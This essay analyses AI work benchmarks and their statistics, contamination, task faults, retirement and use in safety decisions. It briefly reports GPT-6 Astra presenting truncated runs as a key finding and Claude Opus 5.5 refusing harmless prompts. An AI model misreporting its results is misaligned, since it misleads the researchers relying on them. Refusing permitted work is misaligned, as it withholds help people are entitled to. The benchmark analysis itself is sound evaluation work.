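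The builders' interests differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI looks good when its models score well on GDPval. Scale AI and Mercor sell expert-made training data to AI developers, so a test that models fail helps show that developers need more of that data. GDPx's data partners have the same interest. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI and wants a common way to track automation. SemiAnalysis sells newsletter subscriptions and Artificial Analysis's business is comparing models, so both benefit from a test that produces a clear ranking. These interests are a reason to ask how the builders made their tasks hard, though they don't show that the scores are wrong.

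### Very low scores and rankings

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) presents difficulty as GDPx's main strength and credits its "massive headroom" with allowing it to discriminate between future models. Headroom does allow better models to score higher. But the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and a task that a model passes 12% of the time is only as informative as one it passes 88% of the time. By that measure, GDPx at launch provided slightly less information per task about Claude Opus 5.5 than GDPval did about GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9%.

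At launch, the top model on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard scored 12.0% and the fifth scored 8.5%. If each of the 206 tasks counts equally as a pass or a fail, that 3.5-point gap has a standard error of 3.0 points, so chance could explain it. Almost every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks. Those tasks may become useful later, but in early November they didn't help rank the models.

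By November 26, newer models had reached a more informative part of the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%. The gap between first and fifth had grown to 8.4 points, plus or minus 6.9, which is unlikely to be chance alone. But Astra's lead over Fable was 2.9 points, plus or minus 7.4, too small to show which was better. Kan and colleagues describe both models as decisively ahead of all others, but by the same rough calculation, Fable's 5.5-point lead over Carbon has a margin of error of 6.6 points. A task-by-task comparison might still support their claim.

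Safety filters also lower some models' scores, because they block the models from attempting parts of the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues therefore publish another ranking without those three fields. It is a better measure of models' ability, but the full ranking is more useful to a customer who needs help with cybersecurity, since a model that refuses can't provide it.

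The Remote Labor Index had the same problem to a greater degree. Its first six AI agents scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, equivalent to two to six successes in 240 projects, so only four projects separated first place from last. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added an Elo rating, for which people compare two agents' work and decide which is closer to being acceptable. The agents' ratings ran from 411 to 509, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. With a 98-point gap, the highest-rated agent would be expected to beat the lowest-rated 64% of the time, a difference that the pass rates could hardly show.

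Artificial Analysis also uses ratings on AA-Briefcase. In early December 2026, first and fifth place on the *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard were 74 points apart, with 95% intervals of about 10 points on each rating. That gap is about ten times its standard error, compared with 1.7 times for the gap between first and fifth on GDPval-AA in November.

As on GDPval-AA, though, the intervals may leave out variation between tasks and between attempts. Ten rating points correspond to about 1.4 percentage points in a model's share of wins, and 91 tasks, each attempted once, seem too few to measure any model that precisely. AA-Briefcase seems to spread the leaders out more than GDPval-AA, but we can't tell from the published figures how much their order would change with a new set of projects.

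### What happens when evaluators pick tasks that models fail

The easiest way to make a test hard is to write many tasks, run today's models on them and keep the ones they fail, but this also keeps broken tasks.

Making a test harder by keeping only the tasks a model fails also raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose experts write 1,000 tasks, and 50 have a fault that would make even perfect work fail, such as a missing file or a wrong reference answer. A model that can do 80% of the 950 sound tasks fails the other 190 plus all 50 broken ones, so 21% of the tasks kept are broken. With a better model that can do 95% of the sound tasks, just over half of the tasks kept are broken, even though the experts' error rate is still 5%. This kind of filtering therefore requires more checking as models improve.

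Humanity's First Exam, the test of simple prompts from Kelly and colleagues, shows how much filtering and checking can matter. They kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel had failed it. They then grouped the prompts into families of closely related variants and had people try one prompt from each. In 251 families, at least three out of four people solved the prompt. A later audit removed 115 of those families (46%) for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. These prompts took people only about a minute each, and checking a project that takes a freelancer 29 hours is far more work.

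Faults like these are common in published benchmarks. In the October 2026 *Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported eight new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI. Epoch verified one benchmark, called three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because they had published too little information. SemiAnalysis worked with specialist companies partly to avoid such faults. It wanted tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and Kan and colleagues say that it takes real expertise to ensure that such tasks are hard for the right reasons.

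A test made from tasks that a model failed doesn't represent the job, even if every task is sound. If a model can do 90% of a lawyer's tasks and the evaluators draw their test from the other 10%, a score of 12% would be consistent with success on about 91% of the lawyer's work.

APEX-Agents may have this problem to some degree, since its builders used AI models to refine the tasks and make them harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index has a better claim to realism because Mazeika and colleagues didn't choose projects for their difficulty, and the projects' average completion time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But they did choose projects that people could judge easily, which affects what the test covers.

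### Judging a 29-hour project in 11 minutes

Grading a GDPval task takes experts about 27% as long as doing it. At that rate, grading an average Remote Labor Index project would take almost eight hours. With three graders for each of 240 projects, grading one model would take about 5,600 hours.

Grading actually took 11.4 minutes per judgment, or about 137 hours for one model. That is less than 4% of the estimated 3,600 hours per model that OpenAI's first round would have needed, even though the average project takes a person several times as long as a GDPval task.

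Mazeika and colleagues achieved this partly by limiting the kinds of work they included. They built a web viewer that opens dozens of file types, and left out work that graders couldn't easily evaluate in it, such as the server side of a website. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and work that depends on talking to a client or a team. These and other rules reduced Upwork's 64 categories to 43, of which 23 ended up in the test. The remaining tasks are mostly design, video, audio and other work that a person can look at or listen to. A grader can quickly see that an animation is eight seconds long when the client asked for eight minutes, but would need much longer to find a wrong tax assumption in a spreadsheet.

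Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that design work could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. They switched to a simpler question, whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and asked graders to spend no more than 20 minutes grading it.

Grading was also fast because most of the work was bad. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some having more than one of these problems. A grader can reject a deliverable for one obvious flaw, but has to check everything the client asked for before accepting it, so grading will probably slow down as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues also expect graders to agree less often as the work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

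The Remote Labor Index's graders agreed on 94.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts. Comparing this with the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts is misleading because almost every project on the Remote Labor Index failed. Two graders who each passed a random 2.9% of the projects would also agree about 94.4% of the time.

The six agents passed an average of 1.75% of projects by majority vote. If 94.4% is the average agreement between two of the three graders, then at least 6.6% of the deliverables must have received exactly one vote to pass, nearly four times the share that passed by majority. With a single grader per project, the average score would have been roughly 3.4% to 4.6%, about two to two and a half times as high. When scores are this low, a few lenient grades can double a model's score, so the majority vote is especially valuable.

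For the Elo ratings, where graders compared two pieces of AI work, a judgment took 17.4 minutes. Graders gave identical verdicts 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, one grader called a tie. Counting those cases as half agreement, as GDPval's measure does, gives about 75% agreement. This suggests that quick comparisons of visible work can be about as consistent as slow comparisons of office documents, but it doesn't show that these graders were better than OpenAI's, because frequent ties raise the figure.

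### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Evaluators who don't want to write new tasks can raise the pass mark on the old ones. One way is to give a model several attempts at each task and count the task only if all of them succeed. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds *k* times in a row is

*p*ᵏ

This formula turns small differences near 100% into large ones. The table compares two models that succeed 96% and 98% of the time. As in the earlier table on information, "tasks needed" is the number at which the expected gap equals 1.96 times its standard error.

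| Successes required | Score of the 96% model | Score of the 98% model | Gap | Tasks needed | Attempts to grade per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 98% | 2 points | 560 | 560 |
| 4 | 85% | 92% | 7 points | 140 | 570 |
| 16 | 52% | 72% | 20 points | 42 | 670 |
| 50 | 13% | 36% | 23 points | 24 | 1,200 |

With 16 required successes, the gap is ten times as wide and the test needs far fewer tasks. But the last column shows that the evaluators don't save any grading. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, the plain average of the same attempts separates the two models at least as well, so the stricter rule widens the gap without adding information. This is a serious limitation for GDPval, where a person has to grade every attempt.

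Real failures aren't independent. A model that always fails the same 4% of tasks and always succeeds on the others would score 96% however many attempts had to succeed. A model that fails 4% of the time at random would also score about 96% on a single attempt, but its score would fall with each additional attempt required. Repeated attempts are therefore needed to distinguish the two models, which matters to a company that plans to run the same task every day.

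Humanity's First Exam measures both repetition and small changes in the task. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, and each model attempts every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues then estimate the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct. With *c* correct attempts, it is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

A model that gets a prompt right five times out of six scores 83% on it by the ordinary method but 33% by this method. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, which estimates the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

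By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%, although each got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The drop would have been much larger if their failures had been independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% of single attempts right, so independent failures would have given it a family score of 49% (*p*¹⁶), but it scored 80.5%. It tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly. Requiring four correct attempts at one prompt lowered its score only from 95.6% to 93.8%, and most of the remaining drop came from requiring success on all four variants. An evaluator may therefore learn more from rewriting a task slightly than from running it again.

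The stricter score also separated the leaders better. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.2 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on single attempts, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points if we treat the two scores as independent. On whole families, it was 11.9 points ahead, with a margin of 7.7. The stricter score does this by giving occasional failures more weight, closer to that of repeated ones. In the ordinary score, a prompt that a model fails six times counts six times as much as one it fails once, so a few impossible or unusual prompts can have a large effect.

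This also means that a rare problem can lower a score substantially. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and those refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the prompts are harmless.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. They answered 90.8% of the main prompts correctly, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores, and the researchers attributed every miss to human error. Nobody asked the same people to answer 16 related prompts in a row, so a low family score shows that a model is unreliable on simple tasks, but not that a person would do better under the same rule.

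### Requiring every criterion

Another way to raise the pass mark is to give credit only for work that meets every criterion in a rubric. If each task has 13 independent criteria, a model that meets 95% of criteria would pass about 51% of tasks and one that meets 98% would pass about 77%, so the gap between them would grow from 3 points to 26.

GDP.pdf has such a rule, and Artificial Analysis uses other strict rules in several of its tests. AA-AnalystAgent, which has 80 data-analysis tasks, requires five correct answers out of five. In the company's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious made-up claim. AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business programs, gives partial credit for completing some objectives but gives zero if the model breaks a rule about what it must leave alone. This last design seems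 the most sensible for many jobs because it separates mistakes that make work less complete from mistakes that make it unacceptable, while a plain all-or-nothing rule fails work for a missing page number just as it does for a missing liability.

Strict rules only help when scores are already high. GDPx grades law and finance as pass or fail by default, and nearly every model got zero. Kan and colleagues had to give partial credit to get more information from those fields. An evaluator should choose the rule that puts the leading models' scores nearest the middle of the scale, as long as it still measures something customers care about.

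The grading also has to be reliable. On Humanity's First Exam, another AI model checked the grading and flagged only 0.3% of all attempts as possibly correct answers that the grader had rejected. GDPval's experts disagree far more often, and under the simple error model from earlier, each of them chooses the worse deliverable about 18% of the time. OpenAI's first round included three attempts per task. If OpenAI had required a win on all three, with one grader for each, a flawless model would have scored only about 56%. Using the majority verdict of three graders for each attempt would have raised that to 77%, and the remaining shortfall would still have come from the graders' inconsistency.

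### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

A test can also set a higher standard by passing only work that an employer would accept. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggested picking tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them and retesting as models improve. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task.

Epoch then extended the idea to more of its staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each output by the share of criteria it met on a rubric for human employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

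A model that scores 65% on a rubric may not have done 65% of the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric could still give a good deal of credit for running the experiment and writing the report, but a researcher who trusted the finding would have been misled.

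By November, the two companies had newer models. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Because no model fully met the employee standard on any task, an all-or-nothing rule would have given every model zero and hidden the 17-point difference.

A difference measured on so few tasks may not be reliable. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October round had 11 tasks. If the November round had the same number, a 17-point gap would pass the usual 95% test only if the gap's standard deviation from task to task was below about 25 points. That's plausible if Fable was somewhat better at most tasks, but less so if it was far better at a few and worse at others. The October summary also doesn't say how many people graded each output, so we can't use it to estimate how much of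 the gap could come from one person's judgment.

The graders have an advantage over most outside experts because they know exactly what Epoch needs and suffer the consequences if they accept bad work. But they were also judging whether AI could replace their own organization's staff, which might have made them strict. Strictness alone would lower both models' scores but leave the gap between them, unless the graders disliked something specific to one model's style. All the tasks also come from one research group, so even a perfectly measured gap might not hold at a bank or a hospital.

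Epoch has already removed one task, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable version on the first try. Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. This is a useful check on the scoring, since people changed how they work when a model met the standard. But removing tasks that models have mastered also means that later averages can stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

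Other tests give mixed support for Fable's lead. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 was third in early December and no OpenAI model was in the top 15, where the lowest entry was 128 points below Fable. On GDPx, Astra was ahead by 2.9 points, within the margin of error. AA-Briefcase and Epoch's tasks both involve finding what matters in a set of documents and presenting it to colleagues, while GDPx has more engineering and science. Fable may just be better at office work. If so, a company should choose its model by the test that most resembles its own work, even if another test has harder tasks.

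## Replacing tasks, hiding them and retiring a benchmark

Even a test with hard tasks and a sensible pass mark becomes less informative if developers train their models toward it. Sometimes the answers leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. In other cases no answers leak, but a developer trains its model heavily on similar tasks.

### Leaks and practice

A leak raises a model's score without making the model better at the job. Suppose model A passes 60% of tasks it hasn't seen, but has seen the answers to a fifth of the test and passes all of those. It scores 68%. Model B has seen no answers and scores 65%, so it ranks below A even though it is the better model. A leak that reaches only some developers can therefore reverse a ranking. If both models had seen the same fifth, B would lead by 72% to 68%. The ranking would be correct, but both scores would be closer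 to the maximum and B's lead would shrink from 5 points to 4, so a leak that reaches every developer pushes the test toward saturation.

GDPval has no answer key to memorize, but if an expert's deliverable leaked, a model could submit a close copy of it. Graders would probably call that a tie, which counts as a success.

The effect of practice is harder to judge. A developer can pay professionals to write new tasks in GDPval's style, or have its model attempt the 220 public tasks repeatedly with an AI judge grading the results. The higher score is misleading only if the model learns something that helps on the test but not in real office work. For example, GDPval's requests are unusually complete, so a model could get very good at following a detailed brief and still fail to notice when a client's brief leaves out something important.

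### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, shows how leaks and faulty tasks can together spoil a benchmark. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a 2023 test built from problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see.

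Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the benchmark became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what the company found when it examined the remaining failures.

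OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, had serious faults:

- In 49 tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
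- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where faults are bound to be more common. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the record of 80.9%.

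But models passed some of them, which was one of the first signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the record. OpenAI didn't say how many of them earlier models had solved, so they may not explain the rise.

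OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original fix, and up to 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce what it had memorized. AI judges rated how much the model reproduced and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the published examples. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number. Claude quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the original code.

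These examples show that the models were trained on some of the material, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected, so we can't tell from the audit how many points contamination added to any model's score. Contamination also distorts scores more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a skilled programmer will probably fail it, while a model that has memorized the original fix will pass.

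OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested using the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, for now. OpenAI's contamination check found some leaks there too, but they were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In the longer term, OpenAI wants privately written tests, and it gives GDPval as an example because experts write the tasks from scratch and people grade the results. The 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI has since published are less protected from contamination.

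### What hiding a test can do

The obvious remedy is to keep the tasks secret. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 20% to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. The share reached 60% in October.

Yet Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy to keep a test useful. The finding rests on only four private benchmarks, but even if it holds, Artificial Analysis can still be right to hide its tests, because hiding them keeps leaked answers from raising scores. A hidden test can still saturate, since models can improve and developers can practice once they know roughly what the tasks look like. In the earlier example, a private test would have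 correctly ranked model B above model A. If both models later improved until they passed 98% of the tasks, the private test would be just as saturated as a public one, but we could be more confident that both models had mastered the tasks.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking tasks for errors, and OpenAI's audit shows how many faulty tasks three reviewers can miss. One compromise is to publish a sample. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it released a new public subset, adjusted so that models' results on it would be consistent with their results on the private questions.

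OpenAI has 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks, but it also builds models that are evaluated on GDPval. Keeping tasks private prevents every developer except the one that owns them from training on them, so it would be better for an independent organization to hold them.

OpenAI could still use those 1,100 tasks to check whether the public ones have lost their value. If a model has trained toward the public tasks, it should do better on them than on the private ones. For a model that scores about 85%, a difference of more than 5 points would probably not be due to chance. The public tasks are somewhat longer, which could also affect scores, so OpenAI would need to compare the difference with that of a model from before the tasks were published. Having experts grade one model's work once on all 1,320 tasks would cost about $114,000, at $86 per grade.

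### What it costs to replace the tasks

A benchmark's owner can also replace tasks regularly, so that leaked answers soon become useless. This takes little work if a computer can grade the answers and questions are quick to write. For professional work, experts have to write, complete and review each new task.

The earlier estimates of $429 for reviewing a task and $391 for doing it give a rough cost for replacing all 220 public tasks. Nobody has published how long it takes to write a request and collect its reference files, so the table uses the time it takes to do the task as an estimate.

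| Step | Cost for 220 tasks |
|---|---|
| Writing the requests and collecting the files | $86,000 |
| Producing the reference deliverables | $86,000 |
| Five reviews of each task | $94,000 |
| Grading five existing models once on every new task | $95,000 |
| Total | $361,000 |

The last step is necessary because a new model's score means little without older models' scores on the same tasks. The total is about twice the estimated $170,000 for grading one model the way OpenAI did in its first round. An organization that can pay experts to grade several models a year can probably also afford to replace its tasks once a year.

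Rejected tasks could make the cost much higher. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reviewed 1,699 problems several times each and kept only 500, or about ten reviews for each problem kept. If GDPval lost tasks at that rate, replacing the public set would cost about $1 million. That estimate is probably too high, because GDPval's reviewers could send a task back to its author for changes, while the SWE-bench problems came from old software projects.

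New tasks of the same difficulty only help if the old ones have leaked. If GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% without help from leaked tasks, only harder tasks would separate the leading models better.

Simply removing easy tasks doesn't add information. Artificial Analysis runs all 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 but counts only 40 of them in its index, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. On those 40 problems, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap is almost twice as wide on the 40 problems, but in both cases it comes from the same four or five problems.

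### GDPval-AA leaves the index

Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA to the Intelligence Index in January 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes GDPval-AA as one of three replacements for tests that the best models had largely mastered. Artificial Analysis removed it from the index less than ten months later.

| Index version | Released | Weight of private tests | GDPval-AA |
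|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 20% | Included |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 40% | 10% of the index |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 45% | 10% of the index |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 60% | Removed |

The company recorded the removal in its list of changes and its version history but gave no reason in either. When it dropped GPQA Diamond in September, it said that models had saturated the test.

The other changes to the index suggest possible reasons for removing GDPval-AA. In the table of tests that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3, GDPval-AA is marked as not private, and so are SciCode and AA-LCR, the two tests removed with it. Being public can't be the whole explanation, because version 5.0 kept two other public tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf, and added a third with a weight of 15%. GDPval-AA also overlapped with AA-Briefcase, the company's private test of office work, which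 separates the leading models more clearly. Since the leaders are nearly tied on GDPval-AA, it adds little to an index that already includes AA-Briefcase.

Artificial Analysis still runs GDPval-AA as a separate test and adds new models to its leaderboard. This seems a sensible way to retire a benchmark, because the test no longer affects the headline score but people can still use it to compare new models with old ones. A developer could also tell from a sudden drop in score that a new model had lost an ability earlier models had.

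Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators write rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. A rule such as "retire the test when chance could explain the gap between first and fifth place" would let users know what to expect and make it harder for an owner to drop a test just because its results had become inconvenient.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Changing the tests in an index also breaks the record of progress. Three models had scores on the index both before and after the changes of September 2026:

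| Model | Earlier score | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (August) | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (July) | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (July) | 47 |

The first score comes from the August update by Artificial Analysis (2026) and the other two from a July article by Artificial Analysis (2026). The new index was harder, so plotting the scores on one chart would show a collapse in September even though none of these models got worse.

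Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't repair the chart, because the models lost different amounts when the tests changed. The best model led the best open-weight model by 3 points in the previous version of the index and by 12 in version 5.0, published weeks later. Two new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, account for almost 7 of those 12 points.

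A better method is to run some models on both the old and the new test, and use their results to work out how much harder the new one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for many benchmarks at once, estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. It can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take.

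The logistic curve from item response theory gives a simple way to link scores on an old test to scores on a new one. Suppose model A scores 90% on the old test and 50% on the new one. On the curve, these scores put A's ability 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and level with the new test's, so the new test is 2.2 units harder. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above A. C would have scored about 96% on the old test.

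The link is only as precise as the scores it is based on. If each test has 220 tasks, the 2.2 units in this example have a 95% margin of error of about 0.5. If A had scored 98% on the old test, the margin would be about 1 unit, as large as the difference between A and C, because a saturated test gives an imprecise estimate of ability. An evaluator should therefore introduce the new test before the old one saturates, and run both for a while. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time has a similar effect, since the other three-quarters carry over to the next version.

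Raw scores also need adjusting before linking. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models over time. Epoch AI first rescales each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and, if it knows how many questions are faulty, the highest possible score counts as 1. On a quiz with four options per question and faults in 5% of the questions, the usable range runs from 25% to 95%, so a score of 81% becomes 80%. By the same method, a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified would become 97% if its 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve.

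Even careful linking fails if the two tests measure different abilities. If the old test measured neat formatting and the new one measures persistence with messy files, a model's position on the combined scale depends on which test it took. Contaminated scores cause problems too. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' abilities from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI of a given quality gets cheaper. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the models' ranking (correlation 0.998), but it changed the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the main estimate of 0.73. A linked scale can therefore rank models reliably but give unreliable estimates of the gaps between them, which are what matter for measuring progress.

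GDPval's expert-graded series stops with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. To continue it, OpenAI would need experts to grade at least one newer model on the original tasks. Otherwise we can't tell whether expert grades would show the same improvement since April as the grades from GDPval-AA's AI judges.

### When a safety decision depends on the test

A customer who chooses between two tied models loses little by picking the wrong one, but a mistake matters more when a developer uses a test to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI says an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks from its models, is tracking and forecasting the coding abilities that SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure.

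To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer has to show that the model's ability is below some level, and a saturated test can't show this because it doesn't provide an upper limit. The table shows what different results on a 100-question test imply about a model's ability, using the Wilson interval and the logistic curve. Ability is in units above or below the difficulty of the questions.

| Correct answers | 95% interval for the true score | Implied ability |
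|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% to 60% | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 90 | 83% to 94% | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 99 | 95% to 99.8% | 2.9 to 6.3 |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 3.3 to no limit |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an ability of 5. A model with 90 correct answers is clearly below that level. A model with 99 may or may not be, and a perfect score is compatible with any ability above 3.3, so the questions are too easy to show whether such a model is dangerous. A harder test could show this. If its questions had a difficulty of 5 and the model got only 12 out of 100 right, its ability would be at most about 3.6.

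Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which is a serious problem in a product comparison. In a safety test, it overstates the danger and may lead to unnecessary precautions. Broken tasks are worse in a safety test because they hide ability. If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, so a developer that planned to add safeguards at 90% would never add them, however capable its models became.

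A low score can mislead in the same way if the model had poor tools, had too little time or refused the task. The developer therefore has to check that a low score reflects the model's full ability before treating it as reassuring.

If no harder test is ready, the developer can ask experts to try to get the model to do the dangerous task. This is slow and expensive, so they may make only a few attempts. If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%. With so little evidence, the cautious choice is to assume the model can do the task and add safeguards before releasing it.
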